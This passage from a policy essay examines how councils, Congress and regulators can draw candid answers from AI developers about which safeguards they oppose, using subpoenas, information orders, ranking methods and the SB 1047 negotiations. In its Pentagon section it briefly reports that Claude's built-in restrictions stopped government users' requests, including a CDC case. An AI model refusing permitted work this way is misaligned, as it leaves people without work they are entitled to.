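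The EU used a process closer to negotiation. Article 56 of the AI Act, its main law on AI, provides for codes of practice that show developers of general-purpose models how to meet their legal duties. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting, which began in September 2024. Independent experts chaired the work, circulated drafts in November, December and March, and took comments on each. The final code appeared in July 2025.

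Repeated drafts are good at drawing out objections. A company that calls a clause unworkable has to explain how it would reword it, and soon has to respond to a new version. At the end it must decide whether to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses gives up a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act.

The drafting process also gave participants a reason to exaggerate, because they knew the text could still change. Outsiders could see the changes but not who had asked for them. For example, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory would have to assess to a list of further risks to consider. Developers may have pushed for that, but the published drafts don't show whether they did. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had private workshops with the chairs.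 Such workshops may well have produced franker objections, but only the chairs and officials could learn from them.

### Subpoenas and testimony under oath

The US Constitution doesn't mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that the power to make laws includes the power to compel evidence for them. Each chamber lets its committees issue subpoenas, and the majority party normally controls their use. Most companies cooperate before receiving a subpoena, and JD Supra's *Year in Preview* notes that Congress relies mainly on voluntary compliance.

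Defying a congressional subpoena can lead to a criminal contempt charge, which carries up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026) suggests that Trump's Justice Department may be less likely to act on a referral from a Democratic committee chair. Congress can also sue to enforce a subpoena but seldom has, although House Democrats brought several such cases after winning the chamber in 2018. The remaining sanction is publicity, which probably matters more to a company that sells to the public or is courting investors. City councils can also issue subpoenas. New York's council got SpaceX AI to attend a hearing, but the company gave few answers.

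The case of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, shows that sustained pressure can get an answer. In June 2026 he declined an invitation to testify from Senator Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who could not compel him. Warren told the hearing that Huang had claimed there was no evidence of chip diversion but would not come to repeat this under oath. On 1 December he faced more than 11 hours of closed-door questioning in the House. Two days later he testified under oath to the Banking Committee, where he conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

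That is a real change, though by June federal prosecutors had already alleged that billions of dollars' worth of chips and servers had gone to China illegally, which made it difficult to deny. It is harder to establish what Nvidia knew. Huang says the company did not know, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told it. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). With the letters and records, senators could test Huang's account without judging his sincerity.

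A witness before Congress commits perjury, punishable by up to five years in prison, by willfully stating under oath something material that they do not believe to be true. In principle, this covers statements about a company's preferences. For example, it would be perjury for a witness to swear that their company's main objection was to licensing if they knew its directors had resolved to fight liability above all else, though a prosecutor would need the directors' minutes to prove it.

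Making a false statement to Congress under Section 1001 also carries up to five years in prison. The statement need not be under oath, but it must be part of a committee's investigation. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty under this section in 2018. He had written to two committees that work on a proposed Trump tower in Moscow ended in January 2016, although it had continued for months after that. Prosecutors could prove the statement was false because it concerned dates that other people had recorded.

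A careful witness can also mislead without lying. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer replied that his company had once had one, and didn't mention that he had had a personal account too. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and it was the lawyer's job to press him. If a senator asks a developer whether it would oppose outside audits, and the witness replies that the company has always believed in rigorous testing, the witness is just as safe from a perjury conviction.

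A company with no official position on a bill may still have an internal memo ranking the bills its policy staff want to stop. A subpoena for documents can reach that memo, and the company cannot refuse by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because companies have no such constitutional right. It may be able to invoke the First Amendment instead. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the amendment can protect a political campaign's internal strategy messages from disclosure in a lawsuit. Lobbying files are not quite the same thing, and Congress is not an opposing party in a lawsuit. Developers' lawyers would probably still make the argument, so the documents that best reveal a company's preferences may be some of the hardest to get.

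### Information orders from regulators

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file reports or answer specific questions in writing, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies. It asked how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' effects on young people (Claims Journal, 2025) and how they limit children's use. According to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*, the commissioners voted 3–0 for the orders, which gave the companies 14 days to contact FTC staff about what they could produce and 45 days to respond.

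Such orders can reveal facts that a hearing would not. A company that has never tested how its chatbot affects teenagers must tell the FTC so or lie in an official report. The public often has to wait for the results, because the law protects trade secrets and the agency normally publishes a summary of what it found across companies. The FTC issued an earlier set of 6(b) orders, on partnerships between AI developers and cloud computing companies, in January 2024 and published a staff report a year later.

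The statute covers a company's organization, business, conduct, practices and management. The FTC could ask how much a developer spends on testing, and perhaps whether it has estimated the cost of an outside audit. A question about which future law the company would resist most fits that list badly, and the company could reasonably challenge it.

The FTC has moved from studying AI developers to investigating them. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported the inquiry at the end of September 2026. Two weeks later, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent safety incidents. The subpoenas cover some of the same topics as Casar's letters, but they have legal force.

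The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it require a developer (a "provider" in the Act) to hand over the technical documents it must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission can fine a company that ignores the request or gives "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This standard is tougher than American perjury law, because a reply like Bronston's about his company's account, which was true but misleading, could bring a fine.

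A similar power in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines, has been in use longer. In March 2024 the Commission asked Microsoft about the risks of generative AI in its search engine, Bing, including the spread of false information before elections. In May it said Microsoft had not provided some of the internal documents and data it wanted, and gave the company ten days to do so or it could face a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover. A member of Congress who gets an incomplete reply to a letter has no comparable way to compel a full one.

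But Article 91 is tied to compliance with the existing Act, so it gives the Commission no obvious basis for demanding a developer's opinion of a guardrail that Europe has not adopted. The Commission has to go back to consultation for that, and companies can choose what to leave out of their responses.

### California's ban on false statements

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were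 reasonable in the circumstances.

The ban covers unsworn statements and statements that nobody asked for. Its wording does not limit it to statements made in California, so it may cover what a developer tells a council in New York or writes on its own blog. If a company falsely announced that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities, the attorney general would have a case without a hearing.

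The Midas Project, a watchdog group, invoked the law in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can make their commitments vague, which makes violations hard to establish.

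Most answers to Williams's question would fall outside the ban. A developer that falsely told a council it would accept outside audits would be misstating its political preferences, and only indirectly, if at all, its management of catastrophic risk. False reasons for its position are more likely to fall within the ban. For example, a developer could violate it by saying that it opposed an audit because its own tests already caught every serious danger, when it knew they did not.

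### What Congress plans for January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress and their subpoena powers on 3 January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans to use committees to compel industry leaders to testify. Casar has called for AI executives to testify under oath, as he did in August, when the decision was up to Speaker Mike Johnson and Republican committee chairs.

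In October, Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, and other senior Democrats sent letters asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases of their AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend. If the companies' replies are incomplete, the same members may soon be able to subpoena the missing information. Morgan Lewis' *US Congressional Investigations Ahead of the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) lists testing and decisions about when to release powerful models among the AI concerns both parties share, so some of these inquiries could attract Republican support.

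Nvidia may take up much of the committees' time at first. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers have promised to investigate, and its entries for 22 and 23 November are about the chipmaker and the officials who oversaw its exports. The present Senate is already pursuing those officials. In June, Warren could only write to Scott urging him to call Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). By December, the Banking Committee had authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on the 17th.

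Investigations are also easier than legislation while Trump can veto bills, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Democrats plan to introduce bills anyway. Representative Lori Trahan intends to propose that independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards, and that the law specify when companies are responsible for harm their AI systems cause. Even if neither bill passes, a committee could show the text to an executive, who would then find it hard to reply, as Flynn did, that there was no particular proposal to consider.

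## How should the question be put to get a candid answer?

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and other technology and civil society leaders to a closed meeting with more than 60 senators. He asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. He told reporters afterwards that "every single person raised their hands" and that this meant Congress had to try to act, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*.

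The show of hands revealed very little because it couldn't help lawmakers tell apart companies with opposite aims. A company that wanted a federal licensing agency could raise its hand, and so could one that wanted a weak federal law to displace stricter state laws. Fortune (2023) reported that the executives had "loosely endorsed" regulation, with little consensus on what it would look like, and Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) judged that immediate action remained unlikely. When Schumer asked at the next forum who thought AI innovation needed significant federal funding, all the hands went up again, according to Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who was there.

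Senator Amy Klobuchar was somewhat more specific at a hearing in May 2025. According to her office's transcript, she mentioned her bill on the riskiest uses of AI and asked Altman whether "a risk-based approach to regulation" was the best way to place "necessary guardrails" on AI "without stifling innovation". Altman replied, "I do, that makes a lot of sense to me."

Her question at least named a kind of regulation, but it was still easy to agree with. She described the guardrails as necessary and promised that they would not stifle innovation, so a witness who said no would have seemed to be against both safety and innovation. "Risk-based" is also vague enough for each company to assume that its own products are low-risk. Klobuchar had a bill with definitions and duties, but Altman's answer didn't commit him to any of them.

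Acquiescence bias is survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. A well-prepared executive is probably less prone to it than a tired survey respondent, but has a better reason to agree, since endorsing an abstract principle does the company no harm and rejecting it may produce a bad headline.

Open questions don't always work either. Klobuchar also asked Altman what standards or metrics OpenAI uses to judge whether its models' outputs are correct. He said that false outputs were becoming much less common and that users understand the systems' limits, but he named none. The obvious follow-up would have been to ask which metric OpenAI uses and what the latest score was.

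Altman was more informative when Klobuchar asked for his view of AI-made fakes of real people. He said he did not believe anyone could stop people from generating them, because openly released models would be widely available, but that more guardrails on mass distribution were possible. That suggests OpenAI might prefer duties on the platforms that spread fakes to duties on the companies whose models make them. Klobuchar then said there had to be enforcement or damages, and he replied, "Absolutely, we should have all of that." It is hard to know how large a concession this was, because he was not responding to a specific bill.

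### Asking about the text of a bill

Suppose a council member wants to know what a developer thinks of outside audits. Asking "Do you support independent testing?" will almost certainly get a yes. The member can learn more by reading aloud the validation clause in Menin's lead draft and asking whether the company supports it as written.

If the company says no, the member can ask for the smallest change to the text that would get its written support. The reply should show which words the company objects to. A company that wants a narrower definition of "AI model" may be worried about routine software. One that wants to change "validated" to "submitted for validation" would accept the examiner but not the examiner's power to block a sale. Without this question, both companies could have told the council just that they support audits but have concerns about this bill.

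A company asked for amendments can offer one that sounds technical but guts the bill. The council should publish the proposed wording and let critics respond before adopting it. It should also get the company's written promise to support the amended bill. If the company keeps lobbying against the bill after the council makes the change, its stated objection was probably not its main one.

A member can also ask what evidence would change the company's position. Suppose a developer says that audits would delay releases for months. The member might ask whether it would drop the objection if five trial audits each took less than four weeks and leaked no trade secrets. The company should give its threshold before the trials, when it doesn't yet know the results. If it says no result would change its mind, the council can stop commissioning studies of delay, because the disagreement is about something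 else. In fairness, the bill's sponsor should also say what result would make her withdraw the bill.

When four companies testify together, the last to answer has heard the other three and can simply agree with them. A committee can avoid this by having every witness write down an answer before any are read aloud.

### Ranking six safeguards

Williams asked each company for the one guardrail it would resist most. A council can learn more from best-worst scaling, a method the marketing scholar Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s. The respondent sees a few guardrails at a time and picks the ones it would resist most and least, which is easier than ranking a long list or scoring each item out of ten.

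A regulator can show a developer six safeguards in ten sets of three, and ask which safeguard in each set the developer would resist most and which it would resist least. The regulator can arrange the sets so that each safeguard appears five times and each of the 15 possible pairs appears together twice. This balance matters because a safeguard that always appeared beside mild ones would seem to provoke more resistance than it does.

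The table shows one arrangement that works, with answers from an invented developer.

| Set | Safeguards shown | Resist most | Resist least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Incident reporting, published safety plan, shutdown requirement | Shutdown | Reporting |
| 2 | Incident reporting, published safety plan, outside audit | Audit | Reporting |
| 3 | Incident reporting, shutdown requirement, liability | Liability | Reporting |
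| 4 | Incident reporting, outside audit, pre-release approval | Approval | Reporting |
| 5 | Incident reporting, liability, pre-release approval | Approval | Reporting |
| 6 | Published safety plan, shutdown requirement, pre-release approval | Approval | Plan |
| 7 | Published safety plan, outside audit, liability | Liability | Plan |
| 8 | Published safety plan, liability, pre-release approval | Liability | Plan |
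| 9 | Shutdown requirement, outside audit, liability | Liability | Shutdown |
| 10 | Shutdown requirement, outside audit, pre-release approval | Approval | Shutdown |

A safeguard's score is the number of times the developer named it most resisted minus the number of times the developer named it least resisted. Approval and liability both score 4. The outside audit scores 1, the shutdown requirement −1, the published plan −3 and incident reporting −5.

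The developer chose approval over liability in set 5 and liability over approval in set 8, which suggests that it finds them about equally bad. If the council had asked only which guardrail the developer would resist most, the answer would have been either approval or liability, and the council would not have known that the other was about as unwelcome. The scores also show that the developer would resist incident reporting least, so a council that wanted a quick agreement could start there.

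The scores are only relative, though. They always add up to zero, so a company that could accept all six safeguards might have the same scores as one that would sue over every one of them. The council should also ask which of the six the company would support as written. A single company's scores also don't measure how strongly it objects. A developer that ranks the six consistently will always score 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, whether the safeguard it most resists would cost it a little more than the next or a hundred times more.

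A policy team can easily game this method by agreeing beforehand on a false order, with the rule it fears most in the middle, and using it for all ten sets. Its answers would be consistent, so the repeated pairs are better at catching carelessness than deceit. The council can make this harder by questioning the heads of security, finance and policy separately, since they would all have to learn the same false order. It can also include a safeguard whose burden it already knows. For example, large developers must already publish a safety framework in California, so a developer that ranked a near-identical duty in New York as the rule it feared most would need to explain why.

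None of this removes the incentive to name a harmless safeguard, so the council should say in advance how it will use the scores.

### Making candour pay

A regulator can also attach consequences to the answer, so that a company does best by telling the truth. The regulator offers several sets of terms, each suited to a different kind of company, and learns something about a company from its choice. Economists call this a menu of contracts.

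Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, tried this with gas and electricity networks. Each network is a local monopoly, so Ofgem decides how much it may recover from customers. The company knows its costs better than Ofgem does and gains from overstating them. Under the Information Quality Incentive, or IQI, the company's own forecast of its costs determined three things:

- its spending allowance
- an upfront payment, which could be negative
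- the share it would keep of any saving below the allowance, or bear of any overspend

A company that forecast higher costs got a bigger allowance but a smaller upfront payment and a smaller share of any savings. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives the terms in a matrix, with Ofgem's own cost estimate set at 100. Suppose a company knows it will spend 110.

| Company's forecast | Allowance | Upfront payment | Share of overspend it bears | Result after spending 110 |
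| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 2.50 | 50% | −2.50 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 1.19 | 47.5% | −2.38 |
| 120 | 105 | −0.25 | 45% | −2.50 |

With the honest forecast of 110, the company overspends its allowance by 7.5 and bears 47.5% of that, or 3.56. It also receives 1.19 upfront, which reduces its loss to about 2.38. If it forecasts 120 instead, it overspends by 5 and bears 2.25 of that, but it also pays 0.25 upfront, so it loses 2.50. Forecasting 100 also costs it 2.50. The company loses money in all three cases, but it loses the least with the honest forecast.

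The reward for honesty was tiny. In the matrix, a wrong forecast costs the company 0.00125 times the square of the error. An error of 10 costs 0.125, or £125,000 on a budget of £100 million. For the gas distribution networks, Ofgem calculated that a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million would lose only £0.3 million for its bad forecast.

The arithmetic also holds only if the company's forecast has no effect on Ofgem's own estimate. If a padded forecast of 120 persuaded Ofgem to raise its estimate from 100 to 101, the company's loss would shrink from 2.38 to about 2.00, and exaggerating would leave it better off after all.

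The results were disappointing. More than halfway through the price controls for three of the sectors, Ofgem found that companies had systematically forecast more spending than they now expected. Some of the gap may have come from real savings, as Ofgem acknowledged, but some may have come from padding. British Gas, which pays to use the networks, also appealed against an adjustment Ofgem had made to the rewards and penalties, and the competition authority partly agreed. *Electricity distribution*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, puts the resulting cut in network revenue at about £105 million, or less than 0.4%.

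Ofgem considered keeping the IQI with stiffer terms, under which the same £20 million error would have cost £2 million instead of £0.3 million. But Oxera (2020) reports that, for the next electricity distribution control, Ofgem proposed to tie each company's share of savings to how confident it was in its own cost estimates, and to reward ambitious, high-quality business plans separately. In the December 2025 decisions, six of eight companies earned a reward for their plans. According to Oxera (2025), Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending companies requested, up from 84% in the previous round. Companies were evidently still asking for more than Ofgem thought they needed, though the percentage also depends on how strict Ofgem is.

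Ofgem had several advantages that an AI regulator lacks. It could compare similar networks using decades of cost records and see what each company eventually spent. In a 2018 presentation, Ofgem warned against relying only on allowances set in advance when the past is a poor guide or the regulator can't verify costs independently. Both problems apply to audits of AI models. Ofgem also controlled the companies' revenue, whereas a city council would have to find some other reward, such as a longer deadline or a lower fee.

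A simple menu might still work for a measurable burden like time. Suppose a city requires an outside audit and lets each developer choose between a 60-day deadline with no fee and a fine of $100,000 for each day late, or a 180-day deadline with a $3 million fee. A developer that needs 70 days would choose the short deadline and pay $1 million in fines. One that needs 150 days would face $9 million in fines under the short deadline, so it would pay the fee. The two options cost the same at 90 days, so each developer's choice shows whether it expects to need more or less time than that.

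This assumes that the developer gains nothing from delay, since otherwise even a fast developer might pay the fee to put off the audit. It also reveals only one cost. No menu of this kind could reveal what an audit is worth to the public, because nobody will observe the disasters it prevents.

### When an answer can be punished

A developer may also hold back because the government can hurt it in other ways. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a company can lose by refusing the government.

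In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract term letting the department use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, in effect telling a powerful customer which demand it would resist most. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

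On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic estimated the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

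Two courts then disagreed about why the government had acted. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relies heavily on a Pentagon memo saying that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She noted that the private negotiations had stayed respectful for months, and that nobody in the record had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after the designation, and on 4 March one of its officials wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

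The government argued that the dispute was about the contract. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without making a public statement, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. It also pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without such a penalty.

A federal appeals court in Washington accepted much of this on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case about a parallel designation under another law. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which the judges note that the Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million contract in July 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published a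 long article in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the talks collapsed.

The majority also had evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, believed that a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product is not a supply chain risk under the law, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She did not rule on free speech.

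Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. The government had told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

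I find Judge Lin's account of the motive more persuasive, mainly because the memo contains complaints about the press. The government could also have just stopped buying Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the majority is right that Anthropic had been outspoken in its advocacy for years and was punished only after it refused the term.

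If Judge Lin is right, a company can disagree with the government in private but takes a risk by doing so in public. If the majority is right, the refusal itself created the risk, and keeping quiet about it would not have helped. Either way, a developer has reason to be careful when a government that buys its products asks which rule it would refuse to accept. In briefs supporting Anthropic, trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned of a chill on professional debate. These groups had an interest in the outcome, but the fear is plausible.

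Like the Pentagon, New York City buys AI products. The city could promise in writing that its purchasing officials will not use a company's testimony against it. That would remove one reason for companies to be cautious, although the city can't make that promise for the federal government.

### Public or confidential answers

Confidentiality protects a company from some of these risks. It also lets a developer admit that a rule would cost little to follow without annoying its trade association. A developer can also show regulators a security weakness without revealing it to attackers. If Anthropic's experience makes companies more guarded in public, private answers will become relatively more useful.

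The Senate forum offered little of this protection. It was closed to journalists, but each executive raised a hand in front of rivals and dozens of senators, and Schumer told the press the result the same day. The participants may still have talked to each other "unvarnished", as Schumer said they had.

Private answers also have a serious drawback, because a public audience can keep a company honest about costs. Suppose an outside audit would cost a developer $5 million a year. If the developer publicly tells the council that this would be ruinous, its investors may believe it and sell. In private, it can tell the council that the audit is unaffordable and tell investors that the cost is trivial. Rivals, auditors and former employees can't correct a claim they never hear, and a later council can't compare it with what the developer went on to do.

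Companies may understate danger when they answer in public, because admitting that their safeguards are weak could attract lawsuits, hackers and unhappy customers. A council will therefore probably get better answers about cost in public and about specific weaknesses in private.

The council should keep a company's position public even when the evidence for it is confidential. A developer could state openly that it opposes an audit requirement because auditors might leak its methods, then show the council's technical staff in confidence which methods it means. The staff could report whether the evidence supported the claim without revealing what they saw. This requires staff who can judge the evidence and whom both sides trust, and many city councils would have to hire them.

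Publishing anonymous results is less promising. If a council released only the average best-worst scores of four developers, each company could subtract its own scores and learn the combined scores of the other three. Any three that shared their answers could work out the fourth's scores exactly. A developer that wanted to break with its rivals would know this and might not answer candidly.

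## Which guardrails have developers opposed, and which have they accepted?

In July 2024 Anthropic gave California lawmakers a nearly ideal answer when it listed the changes that would win its support for SB 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, aimed to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful AI models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it, Elon Musk backed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California, New York and Illinois have since passed milder laws on the same subject, and some of the companies that opposed SB 1047 have accepted these laws.

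### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its final form, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a plan for managing its risks, called a "safety and security protocol".

Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and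 a senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

The developer judged the risk itself and needed nobody's permission to release the model. The attorney general could sue if that judgment was wrong. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation, so a model that cost $100 million to train could bring a first fine of up to $10 million. The developer could also owe damages. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue.

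### What Anthropic asked to change

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state punish a developer for inadequate precautions even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic warned that a new state agency with no experience of building AI models could easily make the wrong methods compulsory.

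Anthropic proposed that each company write and publish its own plan, and that the state enforce honesty about it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Companies would then have a strong reason to find out what works, and the state would not have to know in advance.

This proposal's weakness is that a company can pay only what it has, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Payment afterwards also can't undo deaths. Wiener liked most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs, according to The Nation (2024). He had argued for doing the safety evaluation "up front".

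He amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that the legislature passed two weeks later. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.

| Anthropic's request | Final text | Granted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or dishonest plans and imminent catastrophes | Fines only after harm or for an imminent threat, but court orders possible for any violation | Partly |
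| Consider the quality of a company's plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Quality is relevant but not conclusive | Yes |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | No division, but a state agency gets some of its powers, and there is a nine-member board | Partly |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | None remain | Yes |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing for computing power and models | None remain | Yes |
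| Drop identity checks on cloud computing customers | Checks remain | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements about a plan or failures to follow it | Protection also covers reports that any model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
| Exclude contractors' staff from the whistleblower rules | Contractors' staff still covered | No |
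| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only if the work cost $10 million or 10% of the original, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a minimum amount of computing | Partly |

Anthropic had promised its support only if lawmakers made all the changes it requested. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It expected companies like itself to be able to manage the burden.

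The July letter doesn't rank the requests, but the August letter suggests an order. Anthropic's first remaining concern was the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors, and its second was court orders before any harm occurred. It listed the cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower clauses under miscellaneous issues. Anthropic apparently objected more to the state judging its safety methods than to any specific duty.

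The amendments pleased few of the bill's other critics. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024) that the changes appeased a couple of leading companies but didn't address the concerns of academics and open-source developers, who release models for anyone to download and modify.

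### Where the other companies ended

OpenAI opposed the amended bill in a letter dated the same day as Anthropic's letter to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, chemical and nuclear threats are national security matters, and that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them. It said that if states competed for the few people who understand these risks, every agency would end up with less expertise. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

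Within hours, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), in which he pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving out of the state would not help a company avoid it. He too would have preferred a federal law, but Congress had not passed one. He also claimed that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill" and so appeared to accept its core duties as reasonable.

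That goes a little too far. OpenAI did object to making the attorney general and a state board responsible for safety plans, and a company that considers a whole bill misplaced doesn't need to object to each clause. But Wiener was right that OpenAI never called the testing or shutdown requirements unworkable, and a lawmaker could not have won its support by amending either one.

Meta objected to SB 1047's testing rules and to being held responsible for what other people do with its models, but it was not specific about a remedy. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the bill was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". The company declined to discuss the August amendments. Google claimed that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to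 Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter.

Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI (now SpaceX AI), disagreed with the others. He posted on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill, citing the risk to the public (Fortune, 2024). He called the decision tough and asked for no amendments in that post.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not on whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had made this argument in its August letter. Although OpenAI wanted the veto, Newsom rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI, which was close to OpenAI's main point.

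### Published safety plans

Developers have resisted published safety plans less than any other safeguard. By the time of the SB 1047 debate, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had all promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such plans, so it would have been awkward for them to oppose a requirement to do so.

Developers disagreed with Wiener over what the state could demand of their safety plans. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained that SB 1047 created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Industry and governments were still working out which tests to use, so a developer could not know whether it had tested enough. Wiener usually replied that he was only asking large laboratories to do the testing they had publicly promised. That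 is a good answer to a company that says testing is impossible, but Meta had promised to run tests of its own choosing, and SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether those tests were good enough.

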